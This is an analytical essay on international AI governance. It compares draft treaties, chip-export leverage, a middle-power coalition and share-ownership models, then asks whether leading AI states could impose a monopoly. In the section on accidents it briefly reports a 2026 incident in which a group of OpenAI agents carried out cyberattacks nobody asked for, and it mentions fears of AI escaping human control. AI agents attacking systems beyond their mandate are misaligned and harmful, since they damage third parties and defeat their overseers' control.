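*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a more detailed draft, would halt frontier AI development, for decades if necessary, instead of giving one body a monopoly on it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone. One possible condition for lifting the halt is a globally monitored development project. That project might become a monopoly, but the draft does not specify who would vote in it.

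Training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal everywhere. Between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded that limit by mid-2025. People could keep using them but could not train them much further. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. A French laboratory would need the consent of both governments to train a medium-sized model, and so would an American or Chinese one.

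The United States and China would accept the same training limits as everyone else, unlike the nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They would also have the most to give up, because they lead the field. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would lose its technological lead.

The two countries would have far more power than the other members, however. They would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could add members. The council would decide by consensus, appoint the head of the technical staff and be able to overrule that person. Other states could recommend amendments, but the council would not have to adopt them. Once the council agreed to an amendment, it would take effect for everyone.

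A challenge inspection, a search of a suspected site at short notice, would need the council's consensus. The United States and China could therefore each block one on their own soil, while other countries could not unless they gained a seat. The draft partly makes up for this through routine monitoring and by letting the United States and China each verify compliance with their own intelligence services.

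Scher and colleagues defend the small council on the grounds that only these two countries are indispensable and that fewer vetoes make it easier to change the rules quickly. But If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an undated companion text, has the same training limits and a very different constitution:

| Subject | US–China council | Companion draft |
|---|---|---|
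| General policy | The council decides | A conference of all members, with one vote each |
| Council | The United States and China at first | Fifteen members, ten of them elected |
| Permanent seats | No fixed list | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council |
| Vetoes | One for each member | None |
| Challenge inspections | Consensus | Majority |

Under the companion draft, if all fifteen members vote, eight could send inspectors to the United States or China over that country's objection. A global halt therefore doesn't require a two-country council, though the two governments might refuse to sign a treaty without one.

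### Penalties for staying out

Scher and colleagues expect most countries to join once they understand the danger. Members could keep using AI chips under supervision and might receive security guarantees. A state that refused to join would generally be unable to buy AI chips or the machines to make them. Sales of other advanced chips, which include anything made with 28-nanometre technology or better, would also need authorisation. That technology dates from about 2011, so the controls could affect ordinary phones and computers.

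If a state appeared to be working towards superintelligence, members could respond with sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans, sabotage and, as a last resort, military attacks on its AI hardware. They could also use these measures against fellow members. A member could act before the council approved, and the council would review the action afterwards. Because the council decides by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself.

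Scher and colleagues justify such attacks as self-defence and rule out annexation, permanent occupation and regime change. Many international lawyers would reject this reading of self-defence because it allows force before any attack is imminent. If those lawyers are right, a state that joined under threat of such an attack could argue that its consent was void under the Vienna Convention.

As under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a member could withdraw if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. But it would have to give twelve months' notice and, before leaving, destroy its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or hand them over to control approved by the council. It could still face attack afterwards. If the United States left while the council had only two members, China alone would approve where American chips went, and it's hard to imagine the United States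 complying.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that governments deciding whether to sign will want a plausible way out, because their views of the risk may change quickly, and that a state with too little freedom is more likely to break the rules. Finke suggests four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. If an outsider began to catch up, the leading members could leave in time to stay ahead.

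Finke's exit clause is meant to let states resume development if the agreement fails, while Scher and colleagues' is meant to prevent a state that leaves from resuming it. A laggard would probably gain little from either. Under Finke's version it would be free to leave, but it might not have the chips to do much development.

### Chips in return for compliance

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a milder use of the same leverage. An international agency would set safety and security standards, and only states that met them could import large quantities of the most advanced AI chips. Only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which control the supply, would need to participate actively in the agreement. A state that fell short could regain access by complying.

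Belfield concedes that critics might see this as an unfair division of the world, as they do the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and names Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as countries that might resent it. Belfield replies that American export controls already restrict chip sales worldwide, and that this agreement would at least give China a way to have them relaxed. This is a good answer for a country the controls already exclude, but a much weaker one for a country that can buy the chips now and would have to accept new conditions.

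The second part of Belfield's plan is a project to build frontier AI, led by the United States with its allies and private companies. It would gradually absorb competing Western projects. China would not take part. Belfield considers a joint project with it neither feasible nor desirable, partly because of espionage. Agreements with adversaries would come last.

The allies could offer money, chips, energy and researchers, and could threaten to build a rival project without the United States. Belfield doubts this threat would be fully credible, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American protection against China. West Germany had a similar problem with the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s.

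### Middle powers against the superpowers

Under another plan, middle powers, which cannot win a race to superintelligence, would form a coalition to stop anyone from building it, including the United States and China. The coalition would seek a halt like the one Scher and colleagues describe, but middle powers would pressure the superpowers to join, the reverse of the usual arrangement.

The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of world GDP and 20 percent of world population. The population condition is harder for rich countries to meet. The European Union, Britain, Japan, Canada, Australia and South Korea together easily exceed the GDP threshold but have only about 9 percent of the world's people, so they would need India or several other populous countries to join.

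Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and limit imports of AI services from them. As an outsider's research became more dangerous, members would jointly escalate from targeted sanctions to broad embargoes and finally to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they would claim a right of self-defence. A superpower that joined could keep trading with the coalition and would gain a powerful group of allies against a rival that had not joined.

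This is coercion by the definitions used here, even though each country applying the pressure is weaker than its targets. The superpowers could refuse and accept the consequences. They might do so by the plan's own reasoning, because a government that thought it was close to superintelligence could decide that reaching it was worth even total isolation. The coalition would therefore need to act early, while its members still had enough to withhold.

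The duties would at least be equal, since the middle powers would accept the same limits. But these powers would give up less, because most have no frontier developers to close down. The Netherlands, South Korea and Japan would still lose valuable exports.

### Shares instead of a treaty

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes relying on share ownership. One or more companies would build AGI under the laws of a host country, probably the United States, and investors anywhere could buy shares. Foreign governments, even rivals of the host, would then have a financial reason to want the project to succeed. Only the version with a single company comes close to a monopoly, and governments might help that company by making it harder for competitors to get advanced chips.

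A foreign government could refuse to take part without a formal penalty, because there would be nothing to sign. If it invested in the company, it would share the profits and have some say. It could also regulate the company's products at home and, as a last resort, seize any data centres on its territory.

A country's say in the company would depend on the kind of shares it held. Bostrom gives an example with three classes, carrying 1, 10 and 1,000 votes a share. Anyone could buy the first, while the others might be open only to citizens of countries that accepted common rules on AI. He also suggests capping any one country's holding at perhaps 20 percent. If one percent of the shares had 1,000 votes each and the rest had one, the holders of that one percent would have 91 percent of the votes, and a country with 20 percent of the company in one-vote shares would have less than 2 percent.

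Bostrom presents the numbers only as an illustration and would prefer both profits and votes to be widely spread. He argues that even unequal shareholding is fairer than an American government project, which would exclude about 96 percent of the world's people. On the Gini scale, where 0 is complete equality and values near 1 mean very few people own everything, he estimates world share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92 and the government project at 0.96. But the comparison depends on influence following ownership, which the share classes could prevent.

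The host government would also be bound by a promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreign shareholders to sell. But it could still halt development, block products and restrict exports, and foreign shareholders could not outvote it on those decisions. Bostrom accepts that, at present, owning shares would not persuade America's rivals to abandon their own projects, though it might make those projects less urgent.

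Leaving would be easier than under any of the treaties, since a government could sell its shares, but it would still be affected by whatever the company built.

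## Whether leading AI states could impose a monopoly on the rest

Most of these proposals would give the United States, or the United States and China together, control over the body that governs frontier AI. Countries that are behind would have to decide whether to accept it. The history since 1919 suggests an argument that many would have no real choice: the leaders would more likely impose an international AI monopoly on laggards than persuade them to join freely. The argument has five premises:

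1. Strong states bind others more readily than they bind themselves.
2. AI leaders stand to laggards as the victors of a war stood to the losers.
3. The leaders can agree, and keep agreeing.
4. They can enforce the monopoly at a cost they are willing to bear.
5. Laggards can neither catch up nor evade it.

The argument needs all five premises to be true. If each had an independent 80 percent chance, all five would hold only about a third of the time. The odds would be somewhat higher than that because the premises are linked. For example, leading states that agree with each other can enforce a monopoly more easily.

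### Binding others first

History mostly supports the idea that strong states impose limits on others before accepting them themselves. President Wilson refused international inspection of American armaments a few months before the Allies required it of Germany, and the five recognised nuclear powers kept their bombs. The main exception is France, which in 1951 accepted a form of the control over its own steel industry that it had wanted for the Ruhr.

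American policy in 2026 fits the pattern. In June President Trump signed an order that invites AI developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to new models before release, but expressly rules out mandatory licensing (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Brookings Institution). In September Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Meanwhile, the United States limits which foreign buyers can get the best AI chips.

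Some people in the leading country want it to bind its own developers. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, outlined a law for frontier developers in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists its five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace of development overall. But Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the plan was poorly received outside Anthropic.

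This premise also creates a problem for the argument, because an international monopoly would bind the leaders too. American companies would have to stop developing frontier AI or work for the new body. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a study for the think tank Chatham House (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), points out that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry through international agreements when it can regulate that industry at home if it chooses. A government that would rather bind others than itself would more likely deny chips to its rivals and leave its own companies free. It would accept an international monopoly mainly if it expected to control it, as the United States would under Forethought's plan, which gives it 52 percent of the equity.

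### Laggards have not surrendered

The victors of 1918 and 1945 had beaten their enemies' armies and obtained their surrender. In 1945 they also occupied the whole of Germany and removed its government. No country has lost its army, government or territory because it was behind in AI. Even the Versailles inspectors, who worked in a defeated Germany with Allied troops on the Rhine, made little progress unless the Allies threatened to occupy more of the country.

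The leading AI states have a large material advantage. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues cite a United Nations scientific panel which found that the United States has roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 percent, leaving about 10 percent for everyone else. But having most of the computing power gives a government no authority over data centres in another country.

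Nine states have nuclear weapons. A monopoly run by the United States and China would leave seven nuclear powers outside it, and one run by the United States alone would leave eight. Britain and France would be very unlikely to go to war with the United States over a training run, but no leading AI state could enforce an AI treaty by occupying a nuclear power.

The comparison with victory might become more accurate later. People who want the United States to race to superintelligence often assume that it would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, perhaps even the ability to disable other countries' nuclear forces. The leader could then dictate terms. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept this assumption for the sake of argument and ask what a rival would do in the meantime. A rival that expected to lose its deterrent would have good reason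 to act first. They see three ways the leader might avoid this danger:

- The rival might not understand what superintelligence could do, but the case for racing assumes that governments do understand.
- The leader might keep its project secret, but this is probably impossible on the necessary scale.
- The rival might believe it could still win, but then the race is close and the leader could lose it.

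The rival might then attack data centres or chip factories with cyberweapons or conventional missiles, betting that the leader would not respond with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman don't claim that superintelligence would give such an advantage. If the military benefits of AI arrived gradually, other states could keep up, and there would be no clear point at which the leader had won or a rival had to strike.

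The leading AI states are not victors now, and they would have to impose a monopoly while the contest was still going on. Their position is closer to that of the United States in 1946, when it had the only atomic bombs and still could not get the Soviet Union to accept the Baruch Plan. An ally that depends on American protection would face coercion rather than imposition, like West Germany in the 1960s, which had its own government and army but could not comfortably refuse the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

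### Washington and Beijing

Krasner holds that imposition requires the major powers to act together or keep out of each other's spheres. In late September 2026 Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in Washington to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

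Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said that it must develop under human control, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). Trump wanted AI development to stay exactly as it was, according to n-tv's *China und USA richten Hotline für KI-Vorfälle ein* (2026).

It is hard to know how much Xi's remark would be worth in a negotiation. China may be genuinely worried, but it is also behind in AI, so a general slowdown would hold back the United States more. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes, and a monopoly would require much more than such access.

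Washington and Beijing are also each building a group of partners. By July, 24 parties had signed the declaration of Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals. By the same month, 29 countries had signed an agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization. A state that lags in AI and is under pressure from one side could therefore look to the other for help. If the two governments respected each other's groups, each could bind its own partners, but there would then be two monopolies and a race between them.

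Amodei's plan shows how hard it would be to reach a common position. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, proposed that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones on pacing AI, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously. The November essay restates this as coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". It also calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first. China would be asked to cooperate on safety while being subject to a policy meant to keep it behind. The Soviet Union faced a harsher version of that offer in the Baruch Plan. Amodei asks much less of China, and his plan would leave several companies developing frontier AI, so he is not proposing a monopoly.

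Britain's approach avoids the question of who leads. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree on what he calls the Manchester Compact. Its principle is that humans must always retain control over AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The compact would provide for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Governments could accept these terms without giving up any developer, so agreement is more likely, but the compact would be only a small step towards a monopoly. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks Britain still needs the support of both the United States and China.

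Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about an agreement between the two. They think superintelligence presents a trust dilemma, in which each state would prefer that neither race but will race if it expects the other to. Each cell below gives an illustrative payoff for the state that is deciding.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Holding back is the better choice if *p* is more than two-thirds. Inspections help because they make each side more confident about what the other is doing.

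But suppose a government values racing alone at 5 because it thinks it would win and could handle the risks. Racing is then worth 3*p* + 2, which is always more than the 4*p* from holding back, so the government would race however much it trusted the other side. Katzke and Futerman argue that such a government has misjudged its own interests, since winning could still mean war or loss of control. They may be right, but an agreement depends on what the governments believe. Trump's comments suggest that the American government values racing alone at closer to 5 than to 3.

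An agreement would also have to outlast the politicians who made it. The Democrats take control of both houses of the American Congress in January 2027, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), and the presidency could change hands two years later. The Allies of 1919 had a signed treaty and a common enemy, but they were still at odds over enforcement by 1923.

### Chips and the cost of enforcement

Controls on chip exports are the leading states' main means of enforcing a monopoly. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. The Netherlands and Japan also restrict exports of chipmaking equipment.

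American policy has changed several times since then. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that divided countries into three groups. Close allies could buy chips freely, about 120 other countries would face limits on how many they could import, and China, Russia and other adversaries would get almost none. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to start complying. The Commerce Department said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

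In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the proceeds. The Commerce Department began reviewing these sales case by case the next month, but Nvidia still could not sell its newest chips to China. A year later the policy was still in dispute. Parekh writes that Amodei and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had disagreed over China all year, and that Huang was due to appear before a Senate committee on 3 December.

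The abandoned rule of 2025 is evidence both for and against the idea that leading AI states could impose a monopoly. The United States was able to write a worldwide ranking of chip buyers without asking any of them. It then decided that the rule was not worth the resentment and lost sales, at a time when few officials regarded AI as an emergency.

The machinery for much stricter control exists. MIRI, the institute for which Scher and colleagues wrote their draft treaty, argues that a coalition could stop outsiders from building superintelligence without including every country, because so few companies can make AI chips:

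- American companies, mostly Nvidia, design the great majority of them.
- TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the processors, in only a couple of plants.
- The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that etch the smallest circuits.
- SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, which are Korean and American, dominate the market for the necessary memory.

Chips also wear out and become obsolete, so a country that could not buy new ones would fall behind even if it kept its old ones. The coalition would add the rewards and penalties in Scher and colleagues' draft and would ban imports of AI services from outsiders.

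This is a good case, but the coalition is partial only in a limited sense. MIRI assumes that both the United States and China are members, which leaves mostly weak countries outside. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries agreed to pause but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, another developer would probably take a couple of years to reach the same point. Enforcement against the rest of the world is thus feasible if China helps. If China stays out, the coalition is left with export controls much like today's, under which Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier.

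MIRI also lists problems that would remain even if China joined. Someone would have to pay for monitoring the countries outside, which might discourage small countries from joining early. Members might secretly move research to countries nobody monitors, and researchers might follow. Better algorithms would reduce the number of chips a dangerous project needs, so Scher and colleagues would ban clusters of more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would therefore have to look for clusters that a medium-sized company could afford, which are much harder to find than the thousands of chips needed for frontier training.

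### A three-month gap

Estimates of how far behind the laggards are depend on which models are compared. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured in days the lag of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Raschka took a model's score on an index of benchmarks and looked for the first date when a publicly available closed model had scored as high.

On 3 December the best Chinese open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind by this measure. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day after that. Earlier releases show no steady trend. DeepSeek-R1, from another Chinese company, was 130 days behind at its release, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind.

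Other comparisons give similar results. The testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Kimi K3.1 Pro at 55, behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, October 2026). A Mozilla study puts Chinese open-weight models about four months behind (Tom's Hardware, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*).

These figures probably make the gap look smaller than it is. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A lead of a given number of days also matters more when progress is fast. The UN panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, a state with a three-month lead would have agents that could handle tasks 35 to 68 percent longer than its rival's agents could. If AI speeds up AI research, as Amodei thinks it has since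 roughly the summer of 2026, a short lead could grow quickly.

Even so, a gap of a few months is a weak basis for imposing anything on China. If negotiations took a year, China could reach today's frontier before they ended.

Open weights also give countries with no frontier developer a way round a monopoly. When demand for Kimi K3 exceeded Moonshot's computing capacity in July, the company stopped accepting new subscriptions within three days. But it still planned to release the weights ten days after the launch, which would let other organisations run and modify the model on their own machines (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). A shortage of chips limited how many customers Moonshot could serve, but did not stop it from building the model or giving it away. An international body could forbid the next generation of models, but it could not recall weights already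 downloaded. Those models would matter less over time, because a country with few chips could not train their successors.

### Three kinds of laggard

The premises hold for only some of the countries that lag in AI, so the mode each country would face depends on how it could respond.

| Laggard | Examples | What it could do in return | Most likely mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near rival | China | Keep racing, supply other laggards, retaliate | Contract, or no agreement |
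| Chip supplier | The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan | Withhold machines, memory or processors | Contract, with some coercion |
| Neither | Most countries | Very little | Coercion, mostly through exclusion |

The United States could not force China to join a monopoly without suffering more harm than it would accept. China has nuclear weapons, its own developers and a growing chip industry, although MIRI thinks China's progress in chipmaking is slow. China would join only if the terms left it better off than racing, which would probably require giving it a large share of the votes.

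The chip suppliers have less bargaining power than their importance to the industry suggests. The Netherlands has ASML's machines, which the leading states need, while West Germany had nothing comparable in its dispute over the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But Japan, South Korea and Taiwan can't easily threaten to withhold chips from the United States, which protects them. They would probably get money and seats, and give up more control over exports than they would like. A joint American and Chinese project would weaken them further, because they could no longer play the two countries off against each other.

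The leading AI states would have what Gruber calls go-it-alone power over most other countries, because they could set up the monopoly and cut off chip sales without those countries' agreement.

A government that cannot buy chips has lost an opportunity but not sovereignty as defined here, because no foreign official has authority on its soil. Inspectors in its data centres would have such authority, but the leading states would need them only in countries that already had many chips, and might leave the rest alone. "Imposed" is therefore the wrong word for many of the weakest states, which would simply go without chips. Imposition in Krasner's sense would occur if the leading states sent inspectors into a country that could not keep them out, or destroyed its data centres.

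Leading AI states can most easily pressure countries with no chips or developers, but those countries don't threaten their lead. The states they have most reason to bind are therefore the hardest to bind. Countries in between have more reason to worry. For example, a country that is buying large numbers of chips but makes none could become a threat within a few years and has little to bargain with.

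### Reasons to join freely

A laggard might also join voluntarily. It may have little prospect of building frontier AI, so it would give up almost nothing by promising not to build any. In return it could get computing power, medicines or a share of the profits. Countries in this position would see the monopoly much as Mexico or Morocco saw the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Governments do seem to want such benefits. Before the UN's first global meeting on AI governance in July 2026, its organisers consulted governments, companies and other groups. Only governments ranked building their own capacity first, while most of the other groups put safety first. Wilkinson and colleagues likewise find that many developing countries care more about getting infrastructure, data and computing power than about regulation. A monopoly could offer other countries cheap access to its models, but it would meet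 their demand for capacity poorly, since it would have to deny them the ability to develop frontier AI.

Fear of accidents is a stronger reason, because a disaster in an American or Chinese laboratory could harm every country. In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with the same faults might take over much of the internet. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

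A laggard that fears AI accidents has an interest in restraining the leaders, much as Sweden wanted the Non-Proliferation Treaty to restrain West Germany. It would gain from a monopoly that slowed development and let outsiders inspect the work, but much less from one that let the leaders pool their chips and go faster. Fear of accidents is thus a good argument for a halt or strict common rules, but it supports a monopoly only if the monopoly is careful. The leaders could win consent by offering laggards inspection rights and a vote on safety decisions while keeping most of the profits.

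Countries can sign an agreement freely or under coercion, and both happened with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An observer could distinguish the two by asking whether a country would still have signed if the leading AI states had promised to sell it chips either way.

### What a crisis would change

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that governments will agree on binding rules for frontier AI until the harm from doing nothing becomes too great to ignore. A crisis might come from frozen financial markets, autonomous weapons or an AI system that its developers could no longer control. Such a crisis would leave less time for decisions and weaken vetoes. They say this would not be desirable, and that past crises have not reliably produced good rules.

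Their precedents give more reason to expect coordination than monopoly. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster led to international norms on nuclear safety, and the 2007–08 financial crisis led to new capital rules for banks, but governments did not hand either industry to a single international body. After the OpenAI incident, the White House and Beijing went no further than setting up a hotline. This is weak evidence because the incident did little damage, but it suggests that a monopoly would require a much larger crisis.

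A major accident in an American laboratory would make the United States more willing to restrain its own companies, which weakens the premise that strong states bind others first. Such an accident could lead to a shared halt. An accident in a lagging country would give the leading states a reason to control everyone else and an excuse to exempt themselves, which could lead to an unequal monopoly.

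A crisis would do the least to turn lagging states into defeated ones. They would keep their governments and armies, and the nuclear powers would keep their weapons. The one exception is a government that had used AI to attack others. The Security Council could treat it much as it treated Iraq after 1991, unless that government was a permanent member or was protected by one.

A frightening accident would have its largest effect on whether the leading states agree. In the trust dilemma, it lowers the value of racing alone, perhaps from 5 to 3, which makes cooperation possible. But both governments would have to understand the accident in the same way. If Washington blamed Chinese sabotage, the crisis could lead to war instead of preventing it. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend diplomatic back-channels and contacts between experts for this reason, and the new channel for AI incidents might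 help. Any agreement would also have to last after the fear had passed.

A disaster would make enforcement politically easier. A government that would not offend dozens of trading partners in May 2025 might do so readily afterwards, and voters might accept inspections, lost chip sales and even attacks on foreign data centres. The practical problems would remain, because a government's fear would not help its inspectors find hidden clusters faster.

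A crisis would not by itself widen the gap between leaders and laggards. It might persuade developers to stop releasing weights, but existing copies would still be in circulation. If the crisis involved the theft of a frontier model, the theft would help laggards catch up just when leaders might try to impose a monopoly.

Wilkinson and colleagues warn that countries that are unprepared or excluded when a crisis comes will have policy imposed on them. They advise governments to draft treaties in advance, agree on unacceptable risks and give their AI safety institutes formal powers to respond. For a country with no chips or frontier models, the best chance of influencing the terms might be a draft treaty that other countries had already agreed to support. After a crisis, Washington and Beijing would have little time to consult it and little need for its consent.
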